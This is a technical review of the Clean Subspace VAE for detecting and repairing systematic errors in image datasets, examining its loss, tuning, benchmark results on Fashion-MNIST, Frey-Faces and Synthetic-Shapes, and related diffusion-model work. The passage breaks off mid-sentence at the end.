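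If the encoder outputs a latent value with a spread of 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler penalty is lower under the inlier distribution when the value is within about 1.1 of zero, and lower under the outlier distribution when it is further away. VAEGMM thus assumes that outliers lie further from zero in the latent space. To repair an item, the model encodes it as if it were clean and decodes the result: x̂ = m( μ(x, 1) ).

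This restricts the code but doesn't separate the clean content from the damage, since the same latent variables describe the boot and the line. As the earlier calculation showed, the model needs at most 2.2 nats to record which damage is present, and doing so improves reconstruction by nearly 800 nats, so the narrow distribution does little to keep the line out of the code. The encoder also gets little training in encoding damaged pictures as clean, because the unlabelled bound weights the clean encoding by q(y = 1 | x), which is close to zero for the pictures that later need repair. VAEGMM produced the worst repairs of any model in the main comparison on all three datasets.

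### One continuous variable tied to the label

Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, argued that a label should not be a latent variable. For example, the label "young" is not enough to reconstruct what makes a particular face in a photograph look young, so that information ends up mixed into the other latent variables. The label also can't be used to make the face slightly younger, and there is no single right way to add a smile.

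The characteristic capturing VAE (CCVAE) ties some continuous latent variables, u, to the label and leaves the rest, v, free. A classifier predicts the label from u alone, which pushes information about the label into u. The model also learns a distribution p(u | y), with a mean and a spread for each label, so that it can generate a u for a chosen label. Unlike M2, CCVAE trains its classifier through the ELBO itself, because u links the item to its label.

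Joy and colleagues tested the separation by moving u from one face to another and measuring how far a separate classifier's log-probabilities for the attributes shifted. When 0.4% of the photographs had labels, the average shift was 1.18 for CCVAE and 2.12 for M2 (lower is better). CCVAE also predicted attributes more accurately at that label rate, 83.2% against 79.4%, but with 6% labelled the two were equally accurate.

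For data cleaning, Eduardo and colleagues made u a single number, with 15 further latent variables in v. The repair keeps v and replaces u by the learned mean for inliers:

x̂ = m( [mean of u for y = 1 ; μ_v(x)] )

The classifier multiplies u by a weight, adds a constant and applies a sigmoid, so all eight kinds of damage have to fall at the same end of u's range. A more serious problem is that the classifier rewards the model for putting information about the error into u, but nothing penalizes keeping a copy in v, which the repair reuses unchanged. In the early experiments, part of the error pattern often remained in the repair. Eduardo and colleagues got good results only after multiplying the classification term by 250,000 on the clothing pictures, where Joy and colleagues had needed no extra weight.

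### The Clean Subspace VAE

The Clean Subspace VAE (CLSVAE), the model that Eduardo and colleagues proposed, gives the errors latent variables of their own and leaves them out of the repair. The decoder receives

z = [ z_c ; y·z_ε + (1 − y)·z_d ]

The latent variable z_c describes the clean content, z_d describes the error, and z_ε is random noise with the same dimension as z_d. The decoder receives z_c and z_d for an outlier (y = 0), and z_c and z_ε for an inlier (y = 1). In the experiments, z_c has 10 dimensions and z_d has 5, for the same total of 15 as the plain VAE.

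CLSVAE is a mixture of two components with a gate, like the robust VAE (RVAE) for tables, but it has one gate for the whole item instead of one for each cell. Its outlier component is a full decoder that can draw a specific white line, while RVAE's is a fixed, broad distribution.

Because the noise carries no information, the model has to describe everything about a clean picture in z_c. Training with the noise also makes the decoder produce clean pictures whenever its last five inputs are close to zero, which the repair relies on. Eduardo and colleagues tried zeros instead of noise, but they worked less well. Eduardo suggests that noise creates a margin around zero, so that the decoder doesn't confuse "no error" with a small error code.

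All three parts have normal priors centred on 0. For each dataset, the researchers chose the priors' standard deviations and two training-loss weights, β and λ, by checking detection on the trusted set. They generated the Synthetic-Shapes dataset, which contains white geometric shapes on black. Frey-Faces contains 1,965 pictures of one person's face.

| Dataset | σ_c (clean) | σ_d (error) | σ_ε (noise) | β | Largest λ |
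|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Shapes | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frey-Faces | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Eduardo and colleagues make σ_c much smaller than σ_d because they assume that clean data vary less. Eduardo reports that these settings change the results, while accepting that in principle they should not. The Kullback–Leibler penalty depends only on the ratio of the encoder's outputs to the prior's standard deviation, so a z_c value of 0.4 under σ_c = 0.2 gives the same penalty as a z_d value of 10 under σ_d = 5. If the prior were ten times as wide, the encoder could multiply z_c by ten and the next layers could divide it by ten, leaving the loss unchanged. The settings probably matter in practice because noisy gradient steps make it hard for the networks to rescale themselves exactly.

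The ratio of σ_d to σ_ε is different, because z_d and z_ε enter the decoder through the same five inputs, so rescaling one also rescales the other. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio is 50. Nearly all the noise lies within 0.3 of zero, and the chance that five numbers drawn from the error prior all fall in that range is about one in four million. Almost all codes near zero therefore belong to clean pictures.

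Two separate encoders map the picture to z_c and z_d. The classifier takes both codes and outputs π, the probability that the picture is clean. It has layers of 7 and 5 units and only about 160 parameters in all. A classifier on z_d alone also worked, but less well. Eduardo's explanation is that z_c gives the classifier context, such as the fact that the picture shows a shirt, so z_d doesn't need to encode it too.

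### The training loss

Two log-probabilities appear throughout the loss:

D₁ = ln p( x | [z_c ; z_ε] ), the fit when the decoder treats x as clean

D₀ = ln p( x | [z_c ; z_d] ), the fit when the decoder can also use the error code

The ELBO for an unlabelled item is

L(x) = E[ π D₁ + (1 − π) D₀ − KL( π ‖ α ) ] − KL( q(z_c | x) ‖ p(z_c) ) − KL( q(z_d | x) ‖ p(z_d) )

where the average E runs over samples of the codes and the noise. The user sets α, the expected share of clean items, and the experiments used 0.6 throughout. The last two terms charge the model for the information in each code.

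For a labelled item, the known y takes the place of π:

L(x, y) = E[ y D₁ + (1 − y) D₀ ] + ln p(y) − KL( q(z_c | x) ‖ p(z_c) ) − KL( q(z_d | x) ‖ p(z_d) )

As in M2, the classifier has dropped out, so a third term trains it on the labels:

C(x, y) = E[ −y ln π − ω (1 − y) ln(1 − π) ], where ω = max(1, N₁ / N₀)

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of labelled inliers and outliers. The Fashion-MNIST trusted set has 100 clean and 80 damaged pictures, so ω is 1.25 and a mistake on a damaged picture counts 25% more than one on a clean picture. A footnote in the paper recommends ω for trusted sets in which outliers outnumber inliers, but the formula gives ω = 1 for those sets and so has no effect. For example, ω is 1 for the Frey-Faces trusted set with ten labels per class, which has 10 clean pictures and 40 damaged ones.

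The total loss, which training minimises, is

−(1/N) [ Σ L(x) + Σ L(x, y) ] + (β/N_l) Σ C(x, y)

with N training items, of which N_l have labels. On Fashion-MNIST β = 100, N = 54,000 and N_l = 180. The ELBO of one unlabelled picture has a weight of 1/54,000, and the classification term of one labelled picture has a weight of 100/180. The ratio is 30,000. It is similar on the other datasets with ten labels per class: about 31,000 on Frey-Faces and 50,000 on Synthetic-Shapes.

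This imbalance is smaller than it looks because there are 300 times as many pictures as labels. At the start of training, when π is about 0.5, the classification term is roughly 77 nats per training picture. In the earlier example, learning a line gained nearly 800 nats for each picture that had one. The term also shrinks towards zero once the classifier gets the 180 pictures right. Still, M2's weight of 0.1·N would correspond to a β of only 0.1.

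The large weight is necessary because the unlabelled ELBO is biased towards classifying pictures as corrupted. The decoder can describe any picture at least as well with 15 informative numbers as with 10 and some noise, and the penalty on z_d does not depend on π. Suppose the error code improves the fit of a clean shirt by 5 nats, perhaps by recording its collar. If π were optimised for that shirt alone, it would follow RVAE's formula, sigmoid( D₁ − D₀ + ln(α / (1 − α)) ), which gives sigmoid(−5 + 0.41), or about 0.01, and the clean shirt would count as an outlier. The prior favours "clean" by only 0.41 nats, so most of the correction has to come from the labels.

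The opposite mistake damages the repairs. Suppose π is 0.1 for a picture with a white line. The term π D₁ then penalizes the decoder, at a tenth of the full weight, for failing to reproduce the line from z_c and noise. The full penalty is nearly 800 nats, so a tenth of it is close to 80, far more than the nats needed to record the line in z_c. With a mediocre classifier, the model therefore learns to store errors in the clean code.

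### Keeping errors out of the clean code

Even a perfect classifier doesn't determine where the model stores the line. For an outlier, the decoder receives both codes, so it can produce the same image whether the line is in z_d alone or in both. Only a small extra penalty discourages the model from storing the line in z_c too, and if it did, the line would reappear in the repaired image.

Eduardo and colleagues therefore penalise dependence between the two codes. Mutual information would measure this directly, but it is hard to estimate, so they use distance correlation, a measure that Székely and colleagues introduced in 2007. It compares distances between items in one code with distances between the same items in the other. Take a batch of n items and let a_kl be the distance between the z_c codes of items k and l. Subtract the mean of row k and the mean of column l, and add back the overall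 mean:

A_kl = a_kl − ā_k· − ā_·l + ā_··

Do the same with the z_d codes to get B_kl. Then

dCorr = Σ A_kl B_kl / √( Σ A_kl² · Σ B_kl² )

with all sums over every pair k, l. The two codes can have different lengths, since only distances enter the formula.

Distance correlation can detect a curved relationship that ordinary correlation misses. Suppose three items have z_c values of −1, 0 and 1 and z_d values of 1, 0 and 1. Each z_d value is the square of the z_c value, so z_c determines z_d, yet their ordinary correlation is 0. The formula gives Σ A_kl B_kl = 72/81, Σ A_kl² = 360/81 and Σ B_kl² = 144/81, so dCorr = 72 / √(360 × 144), or 0.32.

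Training adds the penalty λ·dCorr to the loss. λ rises from 0 to its maximum, 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, over the first half of training, so the codes can form before the penalty reaches full strength. At λ = 1,000, a distance correlation of 0.32 adds 320 nats to the loss. Even independent codes usually have a distance correlation somewhat above 0 in a finite batch, so part of the penalty is unavoidable.

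The distance correlation penalty alone cannot determine which code holds the line. If the line were only in z_c and z_d held nothing, the penalty would be low and every repair would fail. The classification loss could encourage this, because the classifier also reads z_c and its gradient would push the z_c encoder to record whether the picture has damage. A stop-gradient prevents this. The classifier still uses the value of z_c, but the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, treats z_c as a constant. The labels can then shape only z_d, which has to carry the evidence of damage, and the distance correlation penalty discourages a second copy in z_c. The paper describes the stop-gradient as a remedy for a few unstable cases, while Eduardo's thesis states that every CLSVAE experiment used it and that it mattered mainly with small trusted sets and high corruption levels.

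This arrangement assumes that errors are independent of content. Eduardo acknowledges that some aren't. If the camera with the dead row of pixels took most of the pictures of one product, then the dead row is evidence of the product, and accurate codes for content and errors would be correlated. The penalty would push the model away from those accurate codes. He suggests requiring independence only within each class of item, and leaves this to future work.

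Training CLSVAE on Fashion-MNIST took about 40 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 35 for the plain VAE and 50 for CCVAE. The public code, *CLSVAE for Systematic Error Repair*, includes all five models and the three datasets at 35% corruption.

### One picture through the trained model

Take a picture of a boot with a white diagonal line across it. The encoders output the means μ_c, ten numbers, and μ_d, five numbers. The classifier turns these into π, and the score is

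A(x) = −ln π( [μ_c ; μ_d] )

If π is 0.02, the score is 3.9. A clean sandal with π = 0.97 scores 0.03. The natural threshold is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, which flags every picture that the classifier gives a higher probability of being corrupted than clean. How well this threshold works depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

For the repair, the model discards μ_d and decodes

x̂ = m( [μ_c ; 0] )

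Zero is the mean of the noise, so the decoder receives the kind of input it received for clean pictures in training. Eduardo also tried decoding with random noise instead of zeros, but the results were no better, and in a few cases slightly worse. The user doesn't have to search for a good setting of any latent variable, which is often necessary with image-editing models.

CLSVAE narrows but does not close the gap that undermines the CVAE. Training still never involves decoding a damaged boot's z_c without the error code and comparing the result with the clean boot. The repair works if the damaged boot's z_c lies close to those of clean boots, and the noise, the labels and the penalty all push it closer to them.

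The decoder computes all 784 pixels from the ten numbers in μ_c. Ten numbers are too few to encode the stitching on a particular boot, so the repair replaces sharp detail with a smoother average everywhere, including the pixels that the line never touched. This causes the distortion that the experiments measure. Eduardo's remedy is to score every pixel and replace only those that look corrupted. The published repairs redraw the whole picture, so they don't show how much this would help.

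With the earlier invented numbers (σ = 0.1, constants left out), a white line pixel whose repaired value is 0.25 scores 28, and an ordinary pixel that is off by 0.05 scores 0.125, so the two are easy to separate. A clean pixel on the edge of the sole, where the blurred repair is off by 0.3, scores 4.5, so a threshold of 3 would replace it with a worse value. On a white shirt, a line pixel of 1.0 with a repaired value of 0.9 scores only 0.5 and is kept, but this does little harm because the true value must also be close to white. The serious failure occurs when the repaired image still contains the line, because the line pixels then match it, score almost nothing and are kept.

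### Do clean data need fewer latent variables?

The design assumes that a generative model can represent clean data with fewer variables than corrupted data, which Eduardo and colleagues call the compression hypothesis. In his thesis, Eduardo renames it the subspace hypothesis and explains that an outlier consists of a clean item plus an error, so describing it means describing both.

They tested this on Frey-Faces. They trained separate plain VAEs without regularisation, with 2 to 50 latent variables, on the clean pictures and on a version in which 35% of the pictures had one of four fixed 6×6-pixel squares. For each model they estimated the average negative log-probability of its training data, using 250 samples of the latent variables per picture to get a tight bound, and treated this average as the dataset's entropy. The estimate was higher for the corrupted data at every number of latent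 variables. Between 2 and 10 latent variables it also fell faster for the clean data, which suggests that the VAE needed fewer variables to capture the clean faces.

The experiment shows that this VAE finds the corrupted set harder to fit, which is not the same as showing that the set has more entropy. The exact relation is

H(x) = H(x̃) + H(x | x̃) − H(x̃ | x)

Corruption changes the entropy of the data in two ways. It adds the information about which error occurred, H(x | x̃), and removes the information about the clean item that can no longer be recovered, H(x̃ | x). With 65% of the pictures clean and the rest divided evenly among four squares, the added part is at most 1.13 nats per picture. The removed part may well be larger. If each of the 36 covered pixels held just one nat of unpredictable camera grain, a damaged picture would lose 36 nats, an average of 12.6 per picture over the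 whole dataset, and the true entropy would fall. The VAE cannot capture this reduction, because it uses a single variance for all pixels and gains nothing extra from a square that it can predict perfectly.

For CLSVAE, the number of latent variables matters more than the entropy, and the Frey-Faces result is reasonable evidence about that number. A small square hides little of a face the model has seen in hundreds of other pictures, and the model has to represent the square as well as the face. But this is close to the most favourable case, with one person, one corruption level and errors that cover 6% of the picture. The test also compares a clean dataset with a mixture, so it measures the extra variables needed to learn both kinds of picture together. It doesn't show that a single damaged picture needs more variables than a clean one.

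The hypothesis should fail when an error removes more structure than it adds. If a fault blanks nine tenths of an image, the damaged images look nearly alike, and a model can describe them with fewer variables than the clean ones. The same applies to a shop's "no photo available" placeholder, a heavy blur, or a broken logger that writes one constant into every column of a row. CLSVAE might still detect such items, since its classifier learns from labels and needs only a recognisable z_d. It could not repair them, because μ_c would contain almost no information about the original, so the decoder would output some typical clean item. For errors that distort every pixel, Eduardo suggests training on pairs of clean and corrupted versions.

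The variable z_d is too small to describe some other errors. His harder tests for future work include patches of pixels scrambled the same way in several images, and blurred patches in a fixed location. The appearance of such a patch depends on the original content, so five numbers that are independent of the content cannot describe it.

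## How trusted-set size and corruption level changed the results

Eduardo and colleagues tested how much the Clean Subspace VAE (CLSVAE) depends on its labels by varying the corruption level and the size of the trusted set on three image datasets. They corrupted 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% of the images and labelled 5, 10, 25 or 50 per class. Each class is either a kind of content, such as boots, or a kind of corruption, such as a white diagonal line, so the total number of labels depends on the dataset.

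Fashion-MNIST has the 18 classes described earlier. Synthetic-Shapes has 5,000 black pictures, each with a white circle, rectangle, ellipse or triangle in a random position. The damage is one of four white lines in fixed positions. Frey-Faces has one kind of content and four kinds of square damage. The table gives the number of labels and, in brackets, their share of the training pictures.

| Labels per class | Synthetic-Shapes (8 classes) | Frey-Faces (5 classes) | Fashion-MNIST (18 classes) |
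|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 (1.0%) | 25 (1.6%) | 90 (0.17%) |
| 10 | 80 (2.0%) | 50 (3.2%) | 180 (0.33%) |
| 25 | 200 (5.0%) | 125 (8.0%) | 450 (0.83%) |
| 50 | 400 (10.0%) | 250 (15.9%) | 900 (1.67%) |

The shares that Eduardo and colleagues quote are lower because they divide by the whole dataset.

Labels are scarce in only some of these experiments. Frey-Faces has about 1,572 training pictures, so about 236 are damaged at 15% corruption. With 50 labels for each of the four squares, the trusted set contains 200 of these, leaving only about 36 unlabelled damaged pictures for the model to find. On Fashion-MNIST at the same corruption level, 400 of about 8,100 damaged pictures have labels. The Fashion-MNIST results are therefore the most informative about small trusted sets.

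The researchers made five versions of each dataset at each corruption level, using different random seeds. The seed determined the colours of the lines on Fashion-MNIST, and the positions and colours of the squares. Each larger trusted set contained the smaller ones, so going from 5 to 10 labels per class added labels without replacing any.

The paper compares six models. The plain VAE with strong weight decay uses no labels, and the conditional VAE (CVAE) needs a label for every training picture. VAEGMM, CCVAE and CLSVAE learn from the trusted set. VAEGMM gives clean items a narrower prior, and CCVAE ties one latent variable to the label. The sixth model is CLSVAE without its distance correlation penalty. The full design implies about 1,080 training runs. The paper gives exact figures only for 35% corruption with 10 labels per class, and plots the rest.

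### Detection

The next table gives each model's average precision (AVPR) at that setting. The brackets contain the values labelled as standard errors in the paper. A random ranking would score about 0.35.

| Model | Synthetic-Shapes | Fashion-MNIST | Frey-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with weight decay | 0.93 (0.03) | 0.49 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |
| CVAE | 0.47 (0.03) | 0.36 (0.01) | 0.42 (0.02) |
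| VAEGMM | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.66 (0.13) | 0.96 (0.06) |
| CCVAE | 0.98 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.09) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| CLSVAE without penalty | 0.99 (0.0003) | 0.84 (0.10) | 0.85 (0.13) |
| CLSVAE | 0.99 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.08) | 0.99 (0.02) |

On Fashion-MNIST, 180 labels are enough for an AVPR of 0.84, while the label-free VAE reaches 0.49, not far above chance. The VAE's low score fits the earlier argument that a flexible model learns a recurring line as if it were content. Weight decay works much better on Synthetic-Shapes, which Eduardo and colleagues attribute to the dataset being easier.

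The CVAE scores at chance level on Fashion-MNIST despite training with 54,000 labels. Its detection score doesn't use those labels at test time. The network encodes and decodes every picture as if it were clean, and the score is the reconstruction error, so a damaged picture that the network copies accurately looks normal. Labels therefore help detection much more when a classifier learns from them directly than when they only condition the reconstruction.

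CLSVAE and CCVAE are practically tied. Their largest difference is 0.03, on Fashion-MNIST, where the bracketed spreads are 0.08 and 0.09. On these figures, someone who only wanted to find and discard the damaged pictures would have little reason to prefer either model.

### Repair

The models differ much more in how well they restore the pixels that the lines and squares altered. The next table gives the SMSE on those pixels (lower is better). For the black-and-white Synthetic-Shapes, the SMSE is a Brier score.

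| Model | Synthetic-Shapes | Fashion-MNIST | Frey-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with weight decay | 0.049 (0.008) | 1.362 (1.140) | 10.32 (6.118) |
| CVAE | 0.429 (0.114) | 1.732 (0.335) | 3.190 (0.675) |
| VAEGMM | 0.974 (0.009) | 3.161 (1.032) | 22.32 (4.112) |
| CCVAE | 0.031 (0.023) | 1.719 (0.956) | 0.947 (0.123) |
| CLSVAE without penalty | 0.018 (0.024) | 0.854 (0.214) | 0.269 (0.078) |
| CLSVAE | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.572 (0.238) | 0.321 (0.168) |

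Good detection doesn't imply good repair. VAEGMM's classifier detects the damage, but its decoder still reproduces it. On Frey-Faces, VAEGMM has an AVPR of 0.96 but the worst repairs of any model, with an SMSE of 22.32. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 4.7 times the pixels' standard deviation, probably because the squares are still in the repaired images. On Synthetic-Shapes, its repair score of 0.974 is close to the score for complete confidence in the wrong answer, so it must have redrawn nearly all the line pixels as white.

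On Frey-Faces, CLSVAE without the penalty scores 0.85 on outlier detection, lower than VAEGMM, but its repair error is about 80 times smaller.

The CVAE results show that the number of labels matters less than how a model uses them. The CVAE, trained with every picture labelled, has three times CLSVAE's repair error on Fashion-MNIST and ten times on Frey-Faces. Eduardo and colleagues found that it repairs some kinds of damage well and fails on others, and they attribute this to its yes-or-no label.

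On Fashion-MNIST, every competing method has an SMSE above 1, meaning it repairs damaged pixels less accurately than filling them with an average value. CLSVAE does better, with an SMSE of 0.572, but its error is still more than half that of average filling.

### The 58% improvement

In their abstract, Eduardo and colleagues report that with 0.25% of the data labelled, CLSVAE reduces the error by 58% compared with the closest baseline. This result is for Fashion-MNIST, where the error falls from 1.362 to 0.572. The baseline is a VAE with weight decay, which uses no labels, and the spread given in brackets for its error is 1.140.

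The bracketed values may be standard deviations over the five runs rather than standard errors. The standard error of non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean, and equals it only when a single value is non-zero. But the entry for CLSVAE without the penalty on Synthetic-Shapes is 0.018 with 0.024 in brackets. If the brackets contain standard deviations, the standard errors are smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

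The 58% is weak evidence whether the numbers in brackets are standard errors or standard deviations. The two means differ by 0.79. If the brackets are standard errors, their combined standard error (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 1.16, so the difference is 0.7 standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. One or two bad runs of the baseline could produce a difference of that size.

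The comparison with CCVAE on Frey-Faces is much stronger, although the abstract doesn't mention it. CLSVAE lowers the error there from 0.947 to 0.321, a 66% reduction, and the difference is 3.0 standard errors on the less favourable reading. On Fashion-MNIST, CLSVAE's advantage over the CVAE is 2.8 standard errors on the same reading. CLSVAE probably repairs these images better than its rivals do, but the size of its advantage on Fashion-MNIST is very uncertain.

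Some of the spread probably comes from the datasets rather than the models. Fashion-MNIST pictures have black backgrounds, so a black line changes only the pixels where it crosses the garment, while a white line changes nearly all the pixels it covers. A seed that draws several dark patterns therefore creates a different problem from one that draws several white ones. Because all the models used the same five versions, the differences between models within each version would have been more informative than separate averages.

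### What the penalty and the redrawing cost

Eduardo and colleagues say that the distance correlation penalty improves repair slightly on average and makes it more stable. At 35% corruption with 10 labels per class, the evidence for both claims is mixed. The penalty lowers the mean repair error from 0.854 to 0.572 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.018 to 0.014 on Synthetic-Shapes, but raises it from 0.269 to 0.321 on Frey-Faces. None of these differences is large compared with the spreads, which the penalty increases on Fashion-MNIST and Frey-Faces and reduces only on Synthetic-Shapes. The clearest benefit is in detection on Frey-Faces, where the AVPR rises from 0.85 to 0.99 and its spread falls from 0.13 to 0.02. The researchers base their claim about stable repairs on the plots for the other settings.

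Redrawing the whole picture has a cost too. The next table gives each model's distortion, again as SMSE.

| Model | Synthetic-Shapes | Fashion-MNIST | Frey-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with weight decay | 0.015 (0.002) | 0.175 (0.004) | 0.420 (0.033) |
| CVAE | 0.003 (0.0003) | 0.099 (0.001) | 0.111 (0.024) |
| VAEGMM | 0.003 (0.0003) | 0.095 (0.001) | 0.070 (0.003) |
| CCVAE | 0.008 (0.001) | 0.136 (0.003) | 0.270 (0.059) |
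| CLSVAE without penalty | 0.002 (0.0003) | 0.107 (0.002) | 0.172 (0.048) |
| CLSVAE | 0.005 (0.004) | 0.108 (0.002) | 0.177 (0.033) |

VAEGMM has the lowest distortion on both photographic datasets because it copies its input faithfully, including the damage. The VAE with weight decay has the highest, because the strong regularisation that helps it ignore errors also blurs the picture. CLSVAE is in between. CCVAE distorts more than CLSVAE. It sometimes leaves the damage in place, but more often it replaces the damage with the wrong content and also changes the undamaged part of the picture.

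Most of CLSVAE's remaining error is distortion of pixels that needed no repair. A Frey-Faces picture has 560 pixels, of which a square covers 36. If we treat all pixels as equally variable, the repaired square contributes 36 × 0.321, or about 12 units of squared error, and the other 524 pixels contribute 524 × 0.177, or about 93, which is nearly nine tenths of the total. Overwriting only the damaged pixels, as Eduardo proposes, would remove this distortion if the model could locate them perfectly.

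These errors are also measured only on damaged pictures, so they leave out the effects of faulty detection. The Fashion-MNIST training set here has 18,900 damaged pictures. If a user flags the 18,900 most suspect pictures and 80% of them are damaged, the model redraws 3,780 clean pictures and leaves 3,780 damaged ones unrepaired.

### More labels and more corruption

For the other settings, Eduardo and colleagues give only plots and general descriptions. All the models that learn from the trusted set detect outliers better as it grows, on every dataset and at every corruption level. CCVAE and both versions of CLSVAE also repair outliers better with more labels. The researchers don't include VAEGMM among the models whose repairs improve, which is what we would expect if its problem is the decoder and not a shortage of labels.

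The results for the VAE with weight decay and the CVAE stay flat as the trusted set grows because neither model trains on it. Labelling a trusted set is worth the effort only where a model that uses one does better than the label-free VAE.

CLSVAE's advantage in both repair and detection is larger at higher corruption levels, although CCVAE stays close to it in detection. On Fashion-MNIST, each kind of damage appears in about 1,000 training pictures at 15% corruption and about 3,000 at 45%. A plausible explanation is that a model with a single code gains more from learning the damage as content when it is more common, while CLSVAE can use the extra examples to learn a better error code, which it then leaves out of the repair.

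Part of the widening may instead come from the models' settings, which Eduardo and colleagues chose at 35% corruption and kept at the other levels. For example, they set α, the expected share of clean items, to 0.6 for CLSVAE, CCVAE and VAEGMM. The true share ranged from 0.85 at the lowest corruption level to 0.55 at the highest, so 0.6 was a much better estimate at high corruption than at low. The rivals' settings also suited 35% corruption best, and some of them may be more sensitive than others to a change in level.

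There is the least evidence for the hardest combination, few labels and heavy corruption. The paper shows example repairs with 5 labels per class only for Synthetic-Shapes, which Eduardo and colleagues chose because it is easier. The Fashion-MNIST examples at 45% corruption use 10 labels per class. No test went above 45% corruption, and they assume that most pictures are clean, so they didn't test what happens when most of the data are damaged.

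### Settings that a user could not have chosen

The researchers tuned every model at 35% corruption with 25 labels per class, then used the same settings for the smaller trusted sets. On Fashion-MNIST, they therefore used 450 labels to choose the settings for the 180-label result. A user with only 180 labels would have fewer labels for tuning, so the results at 5 and 10 labels per class are probably optimistic for all the models that learn from labels.

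The tuning score was AVPR on the trusted set, which also trains the classifier. A classifier can rank its own training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so many different settings may get nearly perfect scores. Eduardo and colleagues also looked at the repairs of the trusted pictures to check that they were reasonable. A user could do the same, but it takes judgement and some idea of what the clean picture looked like.

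It is harder to say whether the tuning favoured CLSVAE. For the baseline in the 58% comparison, but not for CLSVAE, the researchers tuned weight decay partly on repair error, which requires the clean originals. They acknowledge that this is impossible in practice and say that they wanted the best possible results from that baseline. On the other hand, CLSVAE has more settings to adjust, including three prior widths and the weights on the classifier and the penalty. It also has two encoders, so on 28 × 28 pictures it has about 550,000 parameters, against about 370,000 for CCVAE. The researchers found that separate encoders gave better repairs, but they didn't report a CCVAE of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the extra parameters.

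The best settings also varied considerably between datasets. For example, CCVAE's weight on the classification term was 25 times as large on Fashion-MNIST as on Frey-Faces. A new dataset would need a new search, and Eduardo lists the effort of finding a suitable network and settings among the model's disadvantages.

Every trusted set also contained equal numbers of examples of each kind of damage. The researchers could arrange this because they had created the damage and knew which kind each picture had. Labelling randomly chosen pictures would not guarantee this balance, and no experiment tested a trusted set that lacked one kind of damage.

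### Damage that the tests left out

All the damage was synthetic. Each damaged picture had one line or one square covering less than 7% of its pixels. The damage was unrelated to the picture's content, as the distance correlation penalty assumes.

Eduardo justifies his synthetic errors in his thesis by noting that few public datasets include both error labels and clean originals. Earlier work on data repair used synthetic errors for the same reason, as does most work on blind inpainting, where a model finds damaged pixels and fills them in. Lines are a common substitute for scratches and failed sensors, and square blocks resemble transmission faults. He also argues that his errors are as hard to repair as several real ones, since strong existing models struggled with them. But this only shows that the tests are hard for those models. Real faults could be difficult for other reasons, such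 as varying in shape or affecting some kinds of content more than others.

The thesis includes a list of what the experiments leave open:

- Some errors distort the whole image, which leaves CLSVAE no intact pixels to work from.
- The tests used only images. Eduardo expects the model to work on tables, with an encoder and decoder like those of his earlier robust VAE, but ran out of time to try it.
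- None of the damage came from the real world. He suggests medical scans with artefacts from metal implants, and collections of photographs with real watermarks.
- More complex synthetic errors also remain untested, such as text printed over the image or a patch copied from one image into the same place in others.

Tables may be harder to repair than Eduardo expects. In the image tests, CLSVAE had hundreds of neighbouring pixels from which to infer a missing patch, but a table row may have only a dozen columns that weakly predict one another. If a logger writes 0 into a temperature column, the other columns may not contain enough information to recover the reading, even if the model separates errors from content well.

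Eduardo also suggests using his two models in sequence on real data, first the robust VAE for random errors and then CLSVAE for the systematic errors that remain. The CLSVAE experiments contain no random errors, so they don't test this combination. They also don't measure whether a classifier does better when trained on repaired pictures than when trained without the damaged ones.

### Work since 2022

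Searches by title, model name and author found no paper from 2023 to 2026 that reuses CLSVAE, extends it or compares another method against it. All the evidence about the model therefore appears to come from its designers, though a full citation index might turn up a comparison in a paper on another subject.

The code repository *CLSVAE for Systematic Error Repair* supplies several sizes of trusted set for each dataset, but only at 35% corruption. Testing the claim that CLSVAE's advantage grows with corruption would mean recreating the datasets at other corruption levels, which is easy with lines and squares.

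The closest later work, *Generalizable Data Cleaning of Tabular Data in Latent Space* (Reis, Abdelaal and Binnig, 2024), applies a related idea to tables. It arranges the latent space so that clean rows occupy a known region, then trains operators that shift the code of a faulty row into that region. It uses the same kind of shift for noise, outliers and missing values. CLSVAE, by contrast, is trained without any examples of repairs. The later method is therefore an alternative to CLSVAE and doesn't show whether CLSVAE itself works on tables.

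## Diffusion models trained on a few clean and many corrupted images

The Clean Subspace VAE rebuilds a picture from ten numbers, so its repairs lose fine detail. Diffusion models, the basis of most current image generators, don't have this bottleneck. Since 2023, researchers have been working out how to train them on many corrupted images and a small clean set.

A diffusion model is also a latent-variable model, but its latent variables are noisy copies of the image, each as large as the image itself. Its encoder has nothing to learn, because it only adds Gaussian noise. If X₀ is a clean image and Z is standard Gaussian noise, the copy at step t is

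X_t = X₀ + σ_t Z

where the noise strength σ_t rises from 0 to a value so high that almost nothing of the image remains. The decoder is a network h that receives a noisy copy and its noise strength and estimates X₀. Training minimises the squared error ‖h(x_t, t) − x₀‖². Under this loss, the best possible output is E[ X₀ | X_t = x_t ], the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

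To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and lowers the noise strength a little at a time:

x_{t−1} = x_t − ((σ_t − σ_{t−1}) / σ_t) · (x_t − h(x_t, t))

Suppose σ is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, a pixel's value is 0.9, and the network estimates its clean value at 0.4. The pixel moves a fifth of the way to that estimate, to 0.8, and the network then makes a new estimate. The early steps determine the layout and broad colours, because the network can estimate only those while the noise is strong. The late steps add texture.

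RDDPM, the label-free method described earlier, trains on the corrupted images at every noise strength and softens the loss. The methods below instead train on each corrupted image only at certain noise strengths.

### Corruption by a known amount of Gaussian noise

Ambient Diffusion is a family of methods that Daras, Shah and colleagues began in 2023 with images that had missing pixels. The version for Gaussian noise assumes that a few images are clean and all the others carry Gaussian noise of a known strength σ_n. The clean images form the trusted set, and the user also knows that every other image is corrupted, and by how much.

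A noisy image X_n has no clean version to compare the network's output with. However, we can add still more noise to it, up to a total strength σ_t, and train a network to undo that addition, because we do have the image as it was before. An identity turns such a network into one that removes all the noise:

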